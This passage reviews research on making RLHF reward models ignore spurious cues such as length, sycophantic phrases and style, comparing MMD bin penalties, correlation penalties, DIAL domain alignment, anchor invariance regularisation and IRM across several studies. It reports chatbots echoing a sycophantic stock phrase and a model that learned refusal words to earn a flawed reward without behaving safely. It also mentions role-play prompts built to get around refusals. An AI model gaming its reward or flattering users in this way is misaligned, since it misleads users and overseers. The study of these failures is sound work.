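A developer who already knows which attribute to remove can use it to form the groups. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by an attribute such as length, and train the reward model to give every bin the same distribution of scores:

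total loss = average of −log σ(Δ) + λ · sum over pairs of bins (m, m′) of MMD(scores in m, scores in m′)

MMD, which the EVIAN experiments on toxicity filters also used, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The MMD penalty does not allow long responses to score higher on average, whereas IRM would if the scores predicted the label equally well in every environment.

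To study sycophancy, Wang and colleagues built 1,727 examples in which the user suggests an answer but expresses doubt. They added the words "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response 80% of the time and to the rejected response the other 20% of the time. They trained reward models on these examples together with HH-RLHF, used each one to train a chatbot, and sampled 50 responses from each chatbot to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts. This fell to 62.64% with the penalty above and 19.78% with a "conditional" version, which compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

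The conditional version did so much better because it does not penalize a reward model for scoring correct answers higher. Suppose a reward model ignores the phrase and gives every correct answer 1 point and every wrong answer 0, and the chosen answers are the correct ones. Responses with the phrase average 0.8 points, because 80% of them are correct, and responses without it average 0.2. The unconditional penalty punishes this gap, although it comes entirely from quality. Within the chosen responses, every score is 1 with or without the phrase, so the conditional penalty is zero.

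The fall from 92.67% to 19.78% may overstate the improvement, because a prompt counts only if all 50 responses contain the phrase. If every response had the same chance of containing the phrase, the share of responses with it would have fallen only from about 99.8% to 97%. If the phrase instead disappeared completely from the responses to most prompts, the improvement would be as large as it looks. The user's suggestion in the template was always correct, so the experiment tested whether the penalty could remove a stock phrase, not whether the chatbot would contradict a mistaken user.

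The length experiment used Alpaca data and produced curves rather than a single number. At a given response length, chatbots trained with either version of the penalty tended to win more comparisons than chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit deduction for length. When the reward models ranked 50 responses to each prompt, a heavier penalty moved shorter responses up the ranking. This could mean that the penalty corrected a tendency to overvalue length, or that the model had started to score short answers higher simply for being short. Earlier experiments cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* suggest that a model with the second problem would fail on prompts where people want detail.

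Binning by length has a further problem. Each bin holds single responses to many different prompts, so the part of the score that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels, as it does when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Long responses come disproportionately from tutorial requests, and short ones from factual lookups. The reward model could therefore bring the bins closer together by raising the scores of all lookup answers. This would not change the pairwise loss or the model's tendency to score the longer of two answers higher.

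On film reviews, where the misleading cue was a topic such as music or comedy, the conditional penalty lowered the measured bias for all three topics, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 74% to 58%. That is not far above guessing, and a classifier that guesses would also have no topic bias. The unconditional version reduced the bias less but raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions improved accuracy and reduced the bias, so neither version is always the better choice.

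Bins can also be used to test a finished reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) grouped chosen responses to mathematics problems into length bins and compared reward models' average scores across the bins. For one model, trained by a different method, these averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other models gave lower scores to long solutions. Because the test used only chosen responses, differences in correctness are less likely to explain the pattern.

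### The objection that attribute labels are hard to get

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, object that methods such as IRM rely on annotations of the spurious attributes, which are often hard to acquire for preference data. This objection applies less to a split by source or annotator than to groups defined by an attribute, because the split needs only a record of where each pair came from. The developer must still measure the attribute to check that it varies across the split.

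A short program can annotate attributes other than length and lists. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks, and measures prompt repetition as the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the prompt.

Ye and colleagues answer their own objection in a similar way. They count characters, compute the ratio of distinct words to total words, and ask GPT-4o to rate qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10, so their method needs no environments. One term in the loss penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each attribute within each training batch. A second term requires a larger reward difference when a pair's two responses have similar attributes, because the attributes cannot explain the choice in those pairs. At the settings they used, the second term strengthens the training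 signal for a pair with equal scores by at most about 5%, which is a small effect.

The resulting reward model had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers. An ordinary model correlated strongly with length. The resulting model's average accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best of the other reward models tested. But it ranked only 46.9% of the hardest comparisons correctly, which is below chance, while one of the other models reached 53.0%. A near-zero correlation over a whole test set is weak evidence that a cue no longer affects individual rankings, because opposite preferences on different prompts can cancel out.

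GPT-4o's ratings introduce its errors. Choosing the attributes also still requires judgement, since the list that Ye and colleagues extracted includes helpfulness, which most developers would want the reward to follow.

Counts and ratings both require the developer to name the attribute first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead looks for biases in the behaviour of a trained reward model. For each bias it finds, GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response in existing pairs to add the misleading feature while keeping the content and quality the same. Further training on these pairs improved results on two tests of reward-model bias more than training on the same amount of ordinary preference data did. Performance on a general test was broadly similar.

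These rewritten pairs could also serve as an environment, although *RewardExplainer* does not use them this way. In these pairs, the response with the added feature always loses. If the rewriting preserves quality, the better response still wins as often as in the original pairs. Using the original pairs as one environment and the rewritten pairs as the other would then meet both conditions for a good split.

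### Aligning a labelled domain with an unlabelled one

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains a reward model on preference pairs from a source domain and unlabelled text from a target domain. Here "domain-invariant" means that the model's internal representations look alike in the two domains, which is a different requirement from IRM's. The method, DIAL, adds two outputs to a language model. One is an ordinary reward, trained on the source pairs. The other is trained to distinguish source embeddings from target embeddings. The language model is trained to make the embeddings indistinguishable by reducing the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

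The distance compares what the text looks like in each domain and takes no account of which responses people prefer. IRM compares how well a score predicts preferences and needs labels in every environment. The two can therefore act on opposite features:

| Difference between the domains | Effect of DIAL's alignment | Effect of the IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers are equally common, but the longer response wins 80% of the time in one domain and 50% in the other | None on length | Pushes length out of the score |
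| Good answers are more common in one domain, but the better response wins 75% of the time in both | Pushes quality out of the embeddings | None on quality |

Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the target domain is at most the error in the source domain plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. They measure both errors against a single true reward function, so they assume that people want the same thing in both domains.

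Their experiments mostly satisfy this assumption by construction. In the table, the first three rows show accuracy and the last row shows rank correlation with human grades. The final column is for a reward model trained on labelled target data.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit answers in English, and translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
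| Reddit answers rewritten formally, and in the original wording | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples, and the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fragments of student essays, and whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did as well as training on target labels when the text was translated, which hardly changes which answer is better. On whole essays, which call for a different judgement from fragments, it closed only about 14% of the gap. A simpler method, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses as well as to score them, did slightly better at 0.562. DIAL is therefore useful when the same preferences apply to text that looks different, but these results provide little evidence about separating coding questions from requests for advice, where the preferences themselves may change.

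One experiment planted a misleading cue in a task of finding the odd one out among five foods, four of them from the same category. A reward model trained only on sets where the four were fruit could succeed by choosing whatever was not fruit. When the four came from another category, models trained this way often did no better than guessing. DIAL chose the right item much more often, although it was trained without labels for the new categories.

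Wu and Choudhury also describe how this can fail. If the source sets contain four fruits and a vegetable, and the target sets contain four vegetables and a fruit, the model can align the two domains by treating fruit and vegetables alike where that makes the domains match, and still learn the rule "not fruit". They suggest using more varied target data. A similar ambiguity would arise between two preference datasets if long answers in one played the role of short answers in the other.

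Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL while training a chatbot. After each round of reinforcement learning, they treated the chatbot's newest responses as the target domain, and the chatbot improved faster than it did with a fixed reward model. This resembles a split by collection batch in which only the chatbot differs between batches. But the chatbot's responses get better as it learns, and aligning the two domains discourages the reward model from representing that improvement.

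### When one group has more reliable feedback

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, show what can happen when a penalty treats reliable and unreliable groups alike. Their environments are contexts, meaning different ways of posing the same request. A dangerous request might appear as a multiple-choice question, whose answer a program can check, or inside a role-play designed to get around a refusal, where another language model has to judge the response.

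They first tried V-REx, the penalty on differences in average loss. For two contexts with losses R₁ and R₂, its gradient is proportional to

(R₁ − R₂) · (∇R₁ − ∇R₂).

If the loss in the checkable context, R₁, is lower than R₂, a training step on this term lowers R₂ and raises R₁. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by getting worse at the questions it could answer reliably.

Their alternative, anchor invariance regularisation (AIR), uses the checkable context as a fixed reference:

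penalty = sum over the other contexts c of ( R_c − R_anchor )²

The training code treats R_anchor as a constant during each update, so the penalty can change performance only in the other contexts. Qwen-2.5-14B was trained on safety, moral and mathematics questions. The table gives the share of requests that the model handled correctly in every context, first for prompts built like those in training and then for prompts built differently.

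| Questions | No penalty | V-REx | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, similar prompts | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Safety, different prompts | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral, similar prompts | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Moral, different prompts | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics, similar prompts | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Mathematics, different prompts | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

V-REx did little harm in mathematics, where a program could check most of the answers and the contexts were about equally reliable. The harm was greatest where reliability differed most, which supports the explanation. The same pressure may explain why, in the experiments with inferred groups, Zheng, Shen and colleagues' chatbot lost to standard training on harmful prompts and on summaries when they raised the weight β from 0.01 to 1.

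In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge for the open-ended contexts with a rule that rewarded any response containing words typical of a refusal. With ordinary training, the model learned to produce the words without behaving safely. With AIR, the model also earned the flawed reward, but its responses were much safer according to an independent judge, because the multiple-choice questions still trained it against a reliable standard.

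These experiments trained a chatbot, not a reward model, and measured consistency across contexts rather than the effects of length or flattery. They are still relevant to preference data, where expert labels may be more reliable than crowd workers' labels, and checkable mathematics answers more reliable than votes on casual conversation. A developer could use the reliable group as the anchor, but the model may be unable to match that group's loss on the other group. If the better response wins 75% of the time with experts and 65% with careless annotators, the lowest loss a quality-only model can reach is 0.56 in the first group and 0.65 in the second. The penalty would never disappear, and the model could reduce it by fitting whatever else predicted the careless labels, including length. The groups therefore still need comparably reliable labels, even when one serves as the anchor.

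### Demonstrators as environments

The nearest equivalent to a split by annotator comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of comparisons. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) treat differences between demonstrators as environments and apply the IRM penalty to the reward. They assume that all demonstrators pursue the same goal but add personal preferences, much as annotators might agree about quality but differ in how much they like lists.

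Pooling the demonstrations rewards whatever the most heavily represented experts happened to do. In one experiment, simulated experts crossed a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right by three different routes, with far more demonstrations of one route than of the others. The pooled reward partly followed the popular routes. In this setting, the penalty for expert group e has a simple form:

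penaltyₑ = ‖ average features of e's demonstrations − average features that the learned reward predicts ‖²

A reward that favours one group's route predicts the wrong features for the other two. With the penalty, the learned reward reflected all three routes. In a second grid, where the experts moved from left to right along five paths, the reward increased steadily towards their shared goal.

The method can therefore remove only what differs between experts. If all the experts had taken the same unnecessary detour, the method could not have distinguished it from the goal. Similarly, splitting preference data by annotator does not remove a preference for longer responses that every annotator shares.

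Ovinnikov and colleagues then tested the method on simulated robots. They learned a reward from ten demonstrations per robot, changed the robot's body mass, and trained a new controller with the learned reward. Across five robots and three learning algorithms, the IRM penalty gave a better average result than no penalty in all 15 cases, and a better one than a regulariser that keeps the reward smooth in 14. For one walking robot, the true reward was 169 without a penalty, 917 with the smoothness regulariser, and 2,520 with the IRM penalty.

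The robot results are weaker evidence about annotators than the grid results. The demonstrations differed because the researchers added random noise to a trained controller's actions, rather than because the demonstrators wanted different things. The gains may therefore come partly from a general regularising effect, as some of IRM's gains on coloured digits may have. The researchers also chose the penalty weight separately for each robot, and name sensitivity to this weight as the method's main limitation. Many results varied widely between runs.

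### Comparing the splits on the same pairs

These studies do not show how the splits rank, because the studies differ in task, penalty and measure of success as well as in groups. A direct comparison would need one set of pairs that can be split in all four ways. PRISM and Community Alignment together would provide this, because each pair has a source and an annotator, a language model could tag the prompts by task, and a reference model's errors could be used to infer groups.

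Every reward model in the comparison should use the same penalty and the same range of λ. Two controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- **A random split** shows how much of any gain comes from the penalty's general effect on training.
- **Each split with λ = 0** shows how much comes from giving the environments equal weight.

The test pairs should include some where the longer response is better and some where the shorter one is, as judged by people who did not label the training data. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the 95% interval for a difference in accuracy between two reward models would be about ±4 percentage points. A test of this size could detect gains as large as those in many of the classification experiments, but not the two-point gains from IRM on natural language inference.
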